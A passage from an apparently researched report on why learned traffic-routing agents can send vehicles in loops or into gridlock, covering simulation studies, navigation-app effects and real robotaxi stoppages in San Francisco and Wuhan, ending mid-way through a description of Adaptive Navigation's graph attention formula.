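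Rerouting did worst on the grid in both years. The 2022 paper suggests that rerouting sent all vehicles to whichever route was currently fastest, which filled those roads, and that its travel-time estimates left out the wait at traffic lights. Q-routing's estimates include that wait because its agents learn from the time a vehicle actually took to reach the next junction.

### How Q-routing can send a vehicle in circles

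Suppose junction A has a direct road to a hospital that usually takes 60 seconds. Junction B is 30 seconds from A and sends its hospital traffic through A, so B's estimate is 90 seconds. Then a jam raises the travel time on the direct road to 290 seconds. With a learning rate of 1, chosen for simplicity, a single slow trip raises A's estimate for that road to 290 seconds.

B's estimate does not yet reflect the jam and is still 90 seconds. A therefore estimates that the route through B takes 120 seconds, which is less than 290, and sends the next vehicle to B. B sends it straight back. Each pass raises the estimates a little, because each junction updates its own estimate using the other's increased best time. The vehicle leaves A for B four times and spends four minutes going back and forth before A sends it down the direct road. Where U-turns are not allowed, a vehicle can circle a block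 in the same way.

If the direct road were closed and there were no other route, the two estimates would keep raising each other forever. Network engineers call this the count-to-infinity problem. *Q-caching* (2015), a paper on finding stored content in data networks, notes that Q-routing inherits this problem from Bellman-Ford. The paper's remedy is to route by a second copy of the table that is updated only periodically, so that the estimates can settle between updates.

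In the hospital example, learning both creates the loop and ends it. The Toronto tests were offline, meaning the agents no longer learned. If training had stopped while A's estimate for the route through B was still 180 seconds, every vehicle that reached A on its way to the hospital would have circled forever.

Q-routing is especially prone to this because its agents do not observe the state of the network. An agent's input varies only with the vehicle's destination, so a vehicle that returns to a junction by the same road gets the same instruction as before, unless the agent has learned in the meantime or is trying a road at random. An agent that observes congestion on its outgoing roads may give a different instruction the second time, but this is not guaranteed.

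This may also be why Q-routing failed in Toronto and not on the grid. Toronto's 52 junctions give 2,652 pairs of a junction and a destination elsewhere, while the grid's 26 agents and 30 junctions give 754. Toronto's roads also differ in length and speed limit, so learned estimates can be wrong in more ways. Two neighboring junctions with contradictory estimates for one destination are enough to trap a vehicle, and one trapped vehicle makes the reported average infinite.

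### Loops or gridlock

The 2025 paper attributes the failure to "uncoordinated actions" that can lead to "cascading congestion and gridlock", whereas the 2022 paper cites infinite loops. The 2025 paper does mention infinite loops as a problem that a reliable router of data packets must avoid, but doesn't connect them with its Toronto result.

Loops explain the stranded vehicles in the 2022 test more convincingly than gridlock does. During training, at most 200 vehicles were on the 333 roads at once, far too few to fill the network, and Q-routing delivered nearly as many vehicles per training run as the other methods. Widespread gridlock would have cut that number sharply. A few circling vehicles would barely reduce it, and they would not affect the average travel time, which covers only vehicles that arrive. The test runs revealed the problem because they had no time limit, so a vehicle that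 was merely slow would have arrived eventually.

SUMO's default settings also support this reading, though neither paper reports whether its experiments used them. By default, SUMO teleports vehicles that stand still too long, which usually loosens a physical jam over time. A circling vehicle rarely stands still long enough for SUMO to teleport it, and it keeps circling if SUMO does.

Gridlock is more plausible in the 2025 test, which allowed up to 1,000 vehicles on the same network. But both explanations could be true, because circling vehicles can cause gridlock. Suppose faulty instructions permanently trap three vehicles a minute on the four roads around a block, and each road has room for 14. The roads hold 56 vehicles in total, so they fill up in under 19 minutes, well within a run of 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes).

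Vehicles circling a block all need the next road of the loop, and none turns off to make room, so once the four roads are full, none can move. Queues then grow on the roads leading into the block and hold up vehicles whose own instructions were good. An observer would see the cascading congestion and gridlock that the 2025 paper describes, but the cause would be a routing error rather than too much traffic.

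I think this sequence is the most likely explanation for the 2025 failure, if the network did gridlock. The routes of the first vehicles to get stuck could confirm it, but the published averages cannot.

### Whether coordination made the difference

The 2025 paper presents the Toronto failure as evidence of what happens without coordination. But three other methods without explicit coordination delivered every vehicle in the same test, so the results don't support this claim well.

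In one version of Adaptive Navigation, agents see only their own junction and, according to Arasteh and colleagues, do not communicate with each other. All the vehicles still arrived, and the average trip took 205.8 seconds. Like Q-routing's agents, these agents use the next junction's estimate when they learn, but the paper says they differ in knowing which of their outgoing roads are congested. That knowledge seems to have been enough to keep vehicles from being stranded.

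The other two methods use shortest paths, with and without rerouting. Under both, every vehicle completed its trip, although neither method accounts for what other vehicles will do. Both compute a whole route to the destination, which cannot contain a loop when it is computed. The demand in this test was therefore too low for independent route choices alone to cause gridlock.

In discussing Q-routing's slow and erratic training, the paper gives another explanation, that Q-routing's agents could not observe congestion at neighboring junctions. But the version of Adaptive Navigation without communication succeeded even though its agents could not observe this either. Unlike Q-routing's agents, they could observe the roads right in front of them.

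Trips were slightly shorter when agents also received information from neighboring junctions. The average fell by 2.1 percent in Toronto and 0.6 percent on the grid in the 2025 tests, and by 0.3 percent and 3.7 percent in the 2022 tests. Information from two junctions away made trips longer again in all four tests, and in three of them the average trip was longer than with no communication.

A test of whether coordination prevents gridlock would need enough traffic that uncoordinated vehicles might gridlock, and it would have to vary only communication. In 2025, Arasteh and colleagues ran a heavier scenario, with vehicles entering at a rate 50 percent higher. The average trip in Toronto took 373.4 seconds with fixed shortest paths and 360.8 seconds with rerouting. But they did not include Q-routing or Adaptive Navigation without communication in this scenario. They also reported completion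 rates only for their own method, so the shortest-path methods may have stranded vehicles too.

### Loops in other experiments

Other experiments confirm that Q-routing can send cars in circles even when traffic is light. Meerhof's 2021 bachelor's thesis, *Loop-breaking Approaches for Vehicle Route Planning with Multi-agent Q-routing*, rebuilt Boyan and Littman's irregular grid as a road network in SUMO. The network had no traffic lights, and 2,000 vehicles entered it, one every 15 time steps, which Meerhof describes as a low load. Each time a vehicle reached a junction, the program built it a new route by choosing the exit with the best learned estimate at each junction along the way. If those exits formed a loop, the route would never end, so the program stopped once the route was longer than 72 roads, twice the number of junctions.

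The loops appeared mostly while the agents were still learning, and Meerhof notes that they cause congestion and long travel times. Four changes to the method were meant to reduce them:

- When a route would return to a junction, the vehicle looks for another exit, and if there is none, the program deletes the loop and picks exits at random there.
- Agents raise their estimates for the roads that formed a loop, which makes those roads less attractive.
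- The junction that receives a vehicle also updates its estimates, on the assumption that the trip back would take equally long.
- One trip updates a junction's estimates for every destination, not just for the one the vehicle is going to.

Ordinary Q-routing produced the most loops. The first change, the ban on returning, more than halved them, and the last three combined left only 24 loops in the whole simulation. Two of these three spread new information faster, which fits the idea that loops come from neighboring junctions with outdated or contradictory estimates. Meerhof points out that the third change has a weakness on real streets, because a road can be jammed in one direction and clear in the other.

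Vehicles can also go in circles without any learning. Saifullah and Palmer (*Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing*, 2025) simulated 15 to 55 vehicles on a network of 86 junctions, some of which were temporarily blocked. Vehicles told each other about blocked junctions and computed a new route after waiting eight seconds, but they did not remember earlier blockages, so a vehicle that left one blocked junction and met a second could choose a route back to the first.

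This raised average travel time by up to 682 percent. When vehicles kept a shared list of blocked junctions, the average fell by 76 percent, and the number of route changes per vehicle dropped from 9.8 to 1.7. In the simulation, the time needed to drive along a road did not depend on how many vehicles were on it, so congestion cannot have caused the delays. The choice of waiting times probably made the problem worse. Blockages normally lasted ten seconds, so a vehicle that changed its route after eight seconds would often have done better to wait two more.

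More recent routers have safeguards against wandering. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains 20 vehicles with Q-learning on a network of Manhattan. The longest shortest path in the network has 66 roads, and the experiment ends any trip after 132 roads. This cap limits how long a lost vehicle is simulated but doesn't help it arrive. The agents also begin with estimates taken from shortest-path travel times instead of arbitrary values. These estimates are consistent from the start because each junction on a shortest path is closer to the destination than the one before it.

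Vehicles can also get lost without driving in loops. *DynamicRouteGPT* (2024), which proposes a navigation system based on language models, says routers that learn one turn at a time can leave vehicles in dead ends or lead them off the edge of the road network.

### Learned rerouting in a network close to gridlock

Liu and Laval (2023) examined gridlock more directly in *Drivers' Attitudes Towards Rerouting*, a study for the US Department of Transportation. They built a 9-by-9 grid in SUMO with one lane per road and identical traffic lights at every junction. They tested densities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, presumably as fractions of the density at which traffic stands still. Each vehicle started on its shortest route and could choose a different turn at every junction.

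A small neural network chose among the three roads ahead of a vehicle. Its inputs were the vehicle's direction, the direction of its destination, and whether each road had low, medium or high density. The reward rose when the vehicle moved to a less crowded road and fell when the route became longer. Liu and Laval trained one vehicle and then gave all the others a copy of its policy.

Compared with never changing routes, learned rerouting postponed or prevented bifurcation, the point at which a network with the same number of vehicles can either flow or jam. The benefit shrank as density rose, and at high density the policy had difficulty delaying gridlock. At 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, bifurcation could still occur with rerouting, and flow dropped sharply near the target density. Training gave the most promising results at moderate densities.

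The evidence is fairly weak. Liu and Laval present their results mainly as curves, without giving completion rates or the time until gridlock, and they do not define the "accuracy" by which they judge the training. They also sometimes describe the learned rerouting as random.

They suggest that learning failed at high density either because the reward and the agent's observations were badly designed or because this kind of learning can't control drivers in such traffic. They also note that a vehicle in a nearly full network encounters few different situations, so it has little to learn from. They cite a 2019 study by Laval and Zhou in which learned control of traffic lights was also inadequate in heavy congestion.

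A simpler possibility is that no router could have done much better. In the two-road model of Daganzo and colleagues, even drivers who always avoid the fuller road cannot keep traffic moving after a disturbance once density exceeds half the jam level. At densities of 0.7 or 0.9, there is almost no spare room for rerouted vehicles. The study would have needed to compare the neural network with a simple rule, such as "take the emptiest road that leads toward the destination", to distinguish a failure to learn from a lack of space. If the rule had delayed gridlock and the network had not, the learning would be at fault.

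The study also does not show what happens when many agents learn at the same time, since only one vehicle learned. The shared policy could cause herding, because vehicles at the same junction with the same destination receive the same information and will tend to make the same turn.

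## Simulations of route-learning cars among human drivers

In a series of simulations at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, many cars learn routes simultaneously while sharing roads with simulated human drivers. The studies report longer trips, often for the humans, and learning that is slow or never settles. They were not designed to detect gridlock.

### Human drivers first, then learning cars

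The group's software, RouteRL, usually runs an experiment in three stages. In the first, all the drivers are simulated humans. Each one estimates how long every route takes, updates the estimate after each trip, and tends to choose the route that seems best. After about a hundred simulated days, traffic is close to a user equilibrium.

A share of the drivers then switch to self-driving cars, which make the same trips but learn their routes by reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the experimenters freeze the learned policies and measure how well they work. In *Urban Routing Benchmark for RL-equipped Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (URB), Akman, Psarou and colleagues set the three stages at 200, 6,000 and 100 simulated days. At 250 working days a year, the 6,000 days of learning equal 24 years of commuting.

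Like any vehicle agent in RouteRL, a learning car picks one fixed route a day (from four options in the benchmark) and usually tries only to shorten its own trip. Before choosing, it sees which routes earlier cars chose that day, from no choices for the first car to leave to all the others for the last. These choices don't show how congested a route is, because thirty cars that took the northern route, for example, may be standing in a queue there or may have arrived long ago.

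Freezing the policies keeps random trials from distorting the test, but it also means that only the training stage can show whether traffic had settled. If the cars were still changing their routes on day 6,000, the test measures the policies they had that day, and stopping a week later might have given a different result.

Akman and colleagues' RouteRL paper reported the first results, from small demonstrations of the software in Manhattan and parts of Cologne and Ingolstadt. In Ingolstadt, selfish cars replaced 20 of 100 human drivers. In one of the Cologne experiments, 40 of 100 were replaced by "malicious" cars, which try to make things worse for others. The Cologne experiments showed that self-driving cars can lengthen human drivers' trips. With only 100 vehicles, these experiments provide little evidence of how large the effect would be in a real city.

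### Results of the URB benchmark

URB contains 28 networks from the region around Paris and one from Ingolstadt. Akman and colleagues published results for three of them: Ingolstadt, Provins, and the small town of St. Arnoult. In each, learning cars replaced 40 percent of the human drivers.

The simulations tested four algorithms. In two of them, IQL and IPPO, each car learns independently. IQL gives each car its own neural network for estimating Q-values, while IPPO adjusts route probabilities directly and limits how much they can change in one update. The other two, MAPPO and QMIX, train the cars together. MAPPO works like IPPO but uses a shared evaluator to judge the cars' choices during training, and QMIX combines the cars' separate Q-values into one estimate for the whole group.

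The simulations include three baselines. In the first, the human baseline, the 40 percent keep choosing routes as the simulated humans do. In the second, all-or-nothing, each car takes its shortest route regardless of traffic. In the third, each car picks a route at random. The table shows the change in the average trip of all vehicles relative to the human baseline, calculated from Akman and colleagues' five-run averages.

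| How the 40 percent chose routes | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0% | −4.6% | −2.4% |
| IPPO (independent) | +4.1% | +3.6% | +3.8% |
| IQL (independent) | +6.7% | +3.9% | +4.8% |
| MAPPO (trained together) | +6.3% | +3.9% | +4.0% |
| QMIX (trained together) | +2.9% | +5.0% | +6.2% |
| Random | +7.3% | +4.6% | +4.5% |

Every learning algorithm made the average trip longer than it had been with human drivers alone. In three of the twelve cases, the average trip was longer than with random choice. QMIX was the best of the four algorithms in St. Arnoult and the worst in the other two networks, so the table doesn't support a general ranking. It also doesn't show the effect of joint training alone, because the jointly trained cars learned from a cooperative reward and the independent ones from a selfish reward.

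Akman and colleagues conclude that the algorithms "rarely outperformed humans". The exception was QMIX in St. Arnoult, where the learning cars had shorter trips than the human baseline in four of five runs. Even there, the average trip across all vehicles became 2.9 percent longer. If the learning cars' trips matched the baseline on average over the five runs, and both groups had equally long trips to begin with, the remaining human drivers' trips must have become almost 5 percent longer. The slides by Akman and colleagues also list lower speeds, longer distances and a disadvantage for human drivers, and they call training costly in every case.

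The simulated human drivers in this comparison follow a simple model and had 200 days to adapt to the same repeated trips. Real commuters face more disruption and may choose routes less well, so the result does not mean that people would beat these algorithms on real roads.

The all-or-nothing baseline is more informative, because it ignores traffic yet matched the human drivers in St. Arnoult and beat them in the other two networks. A learning car could have copied it by taking the shortest route every day, if that route was on its list. After 6,000 days of trying four routes, the cars had not found anything as good. This looks more like a failure to learn than a failure to coordinate, since the better pattern required no communication.

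### Failure to converge with two routes

*Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Psarou, 2026) summarizes experiments that show the same problem on a much smaller network. Two routes cross, and vehicles on the shorter one must give way to those on the longer one. After human traffic had reached equilibrium, the researchers replaced some of the drivers with learning cars and tested seven algorithms, three of them independent. Some algorithms never found the best pattern, and others took the equivalent of several years of commuting to find it.

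In this network the best pattern for each car is also the best for everyone, so nobody gains by acting selfishly. The failures must therefore come from the learning itself, not from the price of anarchy, which explains the losses in Pigou's and Braess's examples.

The crossing is one possible cause. When a car tries the longer route, it delays the cars on the shorter one, and their agents record a slow trip. If ten cars are learning and each tries the longer route on 5 percent of days, then on about four days in ten at least one of them is on that route and may hold up the rest. The agents' own trials can thus make the shorter route look worse than it is.

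Psarou and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by varying the departure times, making traffic partly random, and letting the human drivers change routes in response to the learning cars. With these changes, the cars on the two-route network failed to reach the best pattern even after extensive training.

Random variation in travel times greatly slows learning when each car makes only one choice a day. Suppose one route is 10 seconds faster on average, but travel times on both routes typically vary by 30 seconds from day to day. An agent needs roughly 70 trips on each route before the difference clearly stands out from the noise. Those 140 trips take more than half a year of working days, and by then the other agents have changed their routes.

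The researchers also ran the experiment on the Ingolstadt network. After many training episodes, the cars had not reached the best pattern there either. Psarou says the variable travel times showed that the system had been "destabilized", which in this report's terms means that traffic did not settle. Psarou reports longer travel times for both humans and self-driving cars but does not mention vehicles that failed to arrive.

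### What the researchers ask of cities

In *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Psarou, Akman and colleagues argue from these experiments that city authorities should work with machine-learning researchers to monitor and critically evaluate the routing algorithms that car companies propose. The aim is to ensure that the algorithms are fair and at least maintain the road network's performance. They say researchers also need to make the algorithms more robust, fairer and more practical.

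The argument is that training the cars would cause problems both in simulation and on real streets. There are no accurate models of how people choose routes, so a policy that works in simulation may fail among real drivers. Training on real streets would avoid that problem, but residents would endure years of trial and error, including extra emissions, and their reactions would keep changing the conditions under which the cars learn.

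Psarou and colleagues explicitly assume that self-driving cars will all learn their routes by reinforcement learning at the same time. A company has little reason to choose this method as long as it performs worse than taking the shortest route on a map. The experiments are good evidence against training cars this way on public roads, but weaker evidence that self-driving cars in general will slow city traffic, because a company could use a conventional route planner instead.

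Monitoring would still be partly justified without that assumption, because a company that routes thousands of cars can lengthen other people's trips even if its algorithm works perfectly.

### Fleets with different goals

*Social impact of CAVs* (2024), by Grzegorz Jamróz and co-authors, simulates a company's fleet of connected self-driving cars replacing part of the human traffic on two routes with bottlenecks. It compares trips before and after the replacement under different fleet strategies. When the fleet was small and used a selfish strategy, its cars had shorter trips and human drivers had longer ones.

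An invented example shows how the goal matters. A main road takes 10 + n/100 minutes when n cars use it, and a bypass takes 16 + n/100. Of 1,000 drivers, 600 use the main road, which takes 16 minutes, and 400 use the bypass, which takes 20, some of them out of habit. A fleet then replaces 180 drivers on the main road and 120 on the bypass, while the other 700 keep their old routes.

| Fleet's goal | Fleet cars on main road | Fleet's average trip | Humans' average trip | Average of all trips |
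|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fleet | – | – | 17.60 min | 17.60 min |
| Shortest trips for the fleet | 265 | 17.12 min | 17.77 min | 17.57 min |
| Shortest trips for everyone | 230 | 17.20 min | 17.70 min | 17.55 min |
| Shortest trips for humans | 0 | 21.80 min | 17.24 min | 18.61 min |
| Longest trips for humans | 300 | 17.20 min | 17.84 min | 17.65 min |

The selfish fleet saves each of its cars 29 seconds and delays the average human driver by 10. That delay is nearly as long as the 14 seconds caused by a fleet whose only goal is to delay humans, because both fleets crowd the main road, where most of the humans drive. The average travel time across all trips falls slightly under the selfish fleet, so a city that tracked only this average would see an improvement.

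The result depends on which roads people chose before the fleet arrived. If 800 of the 1,000 drivers had used the main road, both roads would have taken 18 minutes. A selfish fleet of 300 that replaced drivers on both roads in the same proportion would then gain by moving some of its cars to the bypass. This would shorten the average human trip by 16 seconds and the average fleet trip by 8 seconds.

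This fits a broader conclusion of *Social impact of CAVs* that people and fleets tend to make similar choices in heavily congested networks, which leaves the fleet less to exploit than on uncongested roads. The simulations also showed that more elaborate strategies, such as malicious ones, may make traffic oscillate and lengthen trips considerably for all drivers, including the fleet's own cars. This could happen, for example, if the fleet fills whichever road people have just moved to, so that people keep switching.

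### Why gridlock was unlikely to appear

URB does not measure completion rates, and Akman and colleagues don't mention stuck vehicles in their results, though there may have been some. Each car's reward is its travel time, so the software must either wait until every car has arrived or give stranded cars a substitute value. If the simulations used SUMO's default settings, teleporting would have loosened most jams before they became permanent.

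Traffic was probably too light for gridlock. The October 2026 study by Psarou and colleagues, which found that selfish cars lengthened human trips, put 1,035 vehicles on an Ingolstadt network of 1,426 roads. Even if they all drove at once, there would be fewer than one vehicle per road on average. Jams can still form around a single busy junction, but a queue that spreads from road to road needs many more vehicles. The benchmark results also suggest light traffic, since a rule that ignores congestion would be unlikely to have done so well if queues had been long.

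Demand was also nearly the same every day. The benchmark repeats one ordinary morning thousands of times, so it never includes the evening of a football match or a day with a closed bridge. In the Shenzhen simulation by Liu and colleagues, a few percent more traffic was enough to go from no gridlock to certain gridlock. Akman and colleagues did test other demand levels, but only in St. Arnoult, the smallest of the three networks.

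The short lists of routes also reduce the risk, because choosing a complete route prevents the loops that can occur in Q-routing. But if many cars' listed routes share roads, the lists concentrate traffic there, and the cars cannot choose quieter streets that are not listed.

The ban on changing routes during a trip makes gridlock more likely, because the cars cannot turn to emptier roads as the adaptive drivers studied by Daganzo and colleagues did. But it also prevents hundreds of cars from turning toward the same uncongested road at once.

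Human drivers who never change their routes could raise or lower the risk. They do not shorten the queue on a road that the learning cars have overfilled by leaving it, but they also cannot all switch to another road at once and overfill that one. The experiments with adapting humans address this point, though the available results cover travel times and convergence, not how many vehicles got through.

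The same three-stage design could test for gridlock fairly directly. Experimenters could raise demand until simulated human traffic only just clears, replace 40 percent of the drivers with learning cars, and switch off teleporting. They could then count arrivals on every day of training. The training days matter more than the frozen test because the cars are then trying routes at random and reacting to one another's changes.

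## Evidence from navigation apps and robotaxis on real roads

In simulations of mixed traffic, cars that learn their own routes can lengthen other people's trips. There is no direct test of this on real roads, because no operator is known to run a fleet that learns routes by trial and error. Related evidence comes from navigation apps, which divert many drivers at once, and from robotaxis, which have stopped in traffic and blocked streets.

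### Models of growing app use

*Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016), from Alexandre Bayen's group at the University of California, Berkeley, models how growing app use affects traffic in Los Angeles. It divides drivers into app users, who know every road, and others, who know little about the small ones. According to a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), the total distance driven fell as app use grew, but traffic on low-capacity roads rose steeply because they had carried so little before.

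*The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022), a thesis from the same group, gives a simple example with a highway and two side roads. Demand for the trip is 20,000 vehicles an hour. The highway has a capacity of 6,000 vehicles an hour and each side road 2,000. Drivers without the app always take the highway, while app users fill the quicker side road first and then the other. When 18 percent of drivers use the app, all three routes take equally long, and adding more app users has no further effect.

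Like other steady-state models, this one leaves out spillback, where queues back up and block the roads behind them. With no app users, all 20,000 vehicles in the model get through a highway built for 6,000, and the thesis's delay formula puts their travel time at about 19.5 times that on an empty road.

Cabannes measures how far traffic is from a user equilibrium as the time the average driver could save by switching alone to the fastest route. If 800 of 1,000 drivers need 30 minutes and the other 200 need 25, the average saving is 4 minutes. Cabannes proved that in this kind of model the average saving never rises as app use grows, and in a model of Los Angeles it fell steadily to zero.

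Moving traffic closer to equilibrium can make trips shorter or longer. Cabannes shows this with 100 cars on a Braess network. Universal app use shortens each trip from 4.25 to 3.75 units of time if drivers previously knew only the middle route, but lengthens it from 3.5 to 3.75 if they knew only the two outer routes.

The routes drivers take without apps may also explain why two models seem to conflict. Cabannes describes apps as spreading congestion, but *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) reports that higher adoption concentrated traffic on fewer roads in every city, based on simulations with routes recommended by Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. In the highway example, apps could only spread traffic because everyone else was on the same road.

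A more realistic simulation did show mild herding. Cabannes used a calibrated Aimsun model of the I-210 freeway corridor near Los Angeles, which more than 75,000 vehicles enter in the peak hour. As the share of app users on one trip rose from 10 to 90 percent, the time drivers could save by switching routes mostly fell, but it rose slightly at 30, 50, 80 and 90 percent. The simulated app updated its travel times every minute, but it relied only on current and past times, so it still sent many drivers to a road that their own arrival then slowed.

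*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) models a worse outcome, in which some traffic gets stuck at the entrance to the network. The apps do better in other models. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues simulated Salt Lake City and found that Google's routes cut travel time by 6.5 percent on average.

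### Measurements on real roads

Cabannes also looked for the effect in traffic data from the I-210. On the afternoon of March 10, 2014, the freeway slowed until it took about as long as four alternative routes on local roads. Travel times then stayed nearly equal from 4 to 5 p.m., as they would at a user equilibrium. Between 2013 and 2017, rush-hour traffic leaving the freeway tripled at one exit that apps often recommended and rose by half at another. Average peak travel times on the alternative routes increased by about 20 percent, or five minutes, from 2014 to 2015, while the freeway still took about 15 minutes.

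The link between these observations and apps is an inference. Cabannes thinks population and job growth alone are unlikely to explain a tripling. But the counters at the exits record only how many cars pass, not whether drivers were following an app or whether they were cutting through or going home.

Complaints from towns have the same limitation. In Leonia, New Jersey, traffic on one street grew from 4,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day between 2014 and 2017, according to the mayor. In Fremont, California, a vehicle-tracking study found that two local roads were carrying 10 percent of the afternoon rush-hour traffic that should have been on a freeway, but the region was also adding jobs much faster than homes. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) collected 90 news articles about traffic incidents caused by navigation technology. The articles show what kinds of harm occur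 but not how common they are, because reporters don't write about streets where nothing changed.

The best field evidence comes from a six-month experiment on Google Maps in ten large US cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). In each city the researchers picked about 100 regularly congested stretches of road. On some days the app gave its usual advice, and on others it steered drivers away from those stretches if another route took about as long. Because whole cities alternated between the two kinds of advice, the researchers could compare each city with itself.

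The change affected under 2 percent of trips. Speeds on the selected stretches rose by about 2 percent, which saves 6 seconds on a five-minute stretch. Across all affected roads, including those that took the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, and by 0.5 percent in the morning and afternoon peaks.

Google tested its own product here, but the design addresses the main weakness of the I-210 data, because demand growth cannot explain a difference between alternating days. The result suggests that ordinary route advice puts more traffic on busy roads than is best for everyone, as theory predicts when routes are chosen separately. However, the test recovered only a small loss, and the published results cover slower traffic but not spillback or gridlock.

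### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes. Fortune (2025) quotes a resident who saw five of them crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed. Suppose employees can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. After an hour, 300 requests would be waiting, and a car that sent a new one would stand still for 15 minutes, even if the road ahead were empty.

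Waymo (2026) told its California regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help, though Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

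*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Stopped Waymo cars blocked transit vehicles in seven of them, and one blocked car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency concedes that the effect of the cars is difficult to separate from that of the power cut.

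### A shared failure to move

The robotaxis stopped because they were all waiting for the same overloaded service. In a cascade caused by route choice, the cars can move, and better routing would prevent the jam. The remedy in San Francisco was more staff or cars that needed less help, because better routing would not have cleared the requests.

A shared failure can still cause congestion that spreads. A car standing in one of two lanes removes roughly half the road's capacity, and the queue behind it can spill back onto other roads. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so particular cars might have had to move before others could. He suspects that arranging this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. This coordination problem resembles a locked loop of full roads, but it arose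 after the cars had stopped.

Route choice could have made matters worse if Waymo kept sending cars into the dark district. In its explanation to the regulator, Waymo said it suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m., roughly an hour after requests began to far exceed their usual level, but it did not say how the cars' routes changed during that hour.

### Later blockages

On the night of March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, China. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) cites the traffic police for the number and reports that some passengers remained inside for up to 90 minutes. So many cars stopping at once points to a common technical fault, because cars that jam one another through their route choices would stop one after another as queues grew.

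The events of July 4, 2026, in San Francisco are harder to classify. Waymo cars stalled in heavy traffic around the fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing. The mayor wrote in a letter quoted by KQED, a local broadcaster, that immobilized cars had blocked key streets, brought traffic to a standstill and trapped city shuttles. Waymo told the news site Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion.

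This case comes closer to gridlock than the others because many vehicles were trying to leave the same area through fewer streets than usual. It is unclear whether the robotaxis caused the standstill or were caught in it until their batteries ran down. If their maps lacked the closures, they might also have headed for the same closed roads, which would make routing part of the cause, but the public accounts do not show whether this happened.

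*Waymo's autonomous vehicles keep getting stuck in a dead-end street* (Hawkins, 2021) reported that Waymo cars kept driving into one dead-end street in San Francisco, up to 50 on some days. Spread over 24 hours, that is about one car every half hour. The case shows that a fleet with shared software can repeat the same odd route many times, but the volume was far too low to fill a road.

### What operators disclose about routing

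Google has published the most. According to its developer page *Set traffic options*, live traffic counts for more when departure is soon, and past traffic counts for more when departure is further off. VentureBeat reported that Google Maps also estimates travel times using machine learning methods developed by its sister lab DeepMind. The routing agents in the simulations learn which road to choose, which is different from learning to predict how long a road will take. Google does not describe its app as learning to choose roads.

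The difference is smaller than it sounds because the app's forecasts depend partly on trips that its own advice produced. If it sends too many drivers down a street on Monday, their slow trips can affect its advice on Tuesday. This feedback could make traffic swing from day to day, depending on how strongly the app reacts to new data, which Google has not published. Arora and Kreidieh state that none of the leading navigation products yet optimizes routes for the whole network.

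Neither Waymo nor Baidu appears to have disclosed how its fleet chooses routes, how much its cars take one another into account, or whether any routing policy learns from the cars' travel times. Waymo's public explanations of what happened during the power cut cover traffic signals, remote staff and emergency procedures. According to SFCTA, the company declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

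### What a field observation would need

To show that learned routes caused a cascade, researchers would need three kinds of data from the same network at the same time. Route logs would show which road the software chose for each car, when it chose it, and which travel-time estimates it used. Without these logs, researchers could not tell whether a line of robotaxis on one street resulted from routing or a shared breakdown. The fleet's share of traffic on each road would show whether it had enough cars to affect congestion. Queue data would show whether the road filled and then blocked the junction behind it. To attribute the cascade to learning in particular, researchers would also need to know when the routing policy changed and compare traffic before and after.

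Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways* (2026) reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 and that the company paused freeway rides in all its US markets. The ban moved trips to other roads on a known date, so a city with route logs and queue data could make such a comparison by checking what happened on those roads. Because a regulator caused the change, the comparison would not show the effects of learning.

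San Francisco could not do this with the data it has. The city cannot see the detailed reports on stopped cars that Waymo sends to the state, because Waymo claims they are confidential. The city has asked for the number, duration and location of the stops, but even with that data it would not know which routes the cars were following.

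## Coordination by sharing traffic information and training agents together

The leading navigation products do not yet plan routes for a whole road network, so most of the evidence on coordinated routing comes from simulations. In the simplest form of coordination, agents share information about where traffic is slow. Adaptive Navigation shares this information between neighboring junctions, and it got every vehicle to its destination in the Toronto tests where Q-routing failed.

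### How a junction combines its neighbors' reports

In Adaptive Navigation, an intersection agent marks each road leading out of its junction as congested (1) or clear (0). A road counts as congested if traffic on it moves at less than a set fraction of the speed on an empty road. In the versions with communication, the agent also receives the marks of neighboring junctions. A graph attention network, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each report, combines them. Arasteh and colleagues define the combination as

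e_ij = a(H_i, H_j), with H_j = ω · s_j

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

s′_i = σ( Σ_j α_ij · H_j )

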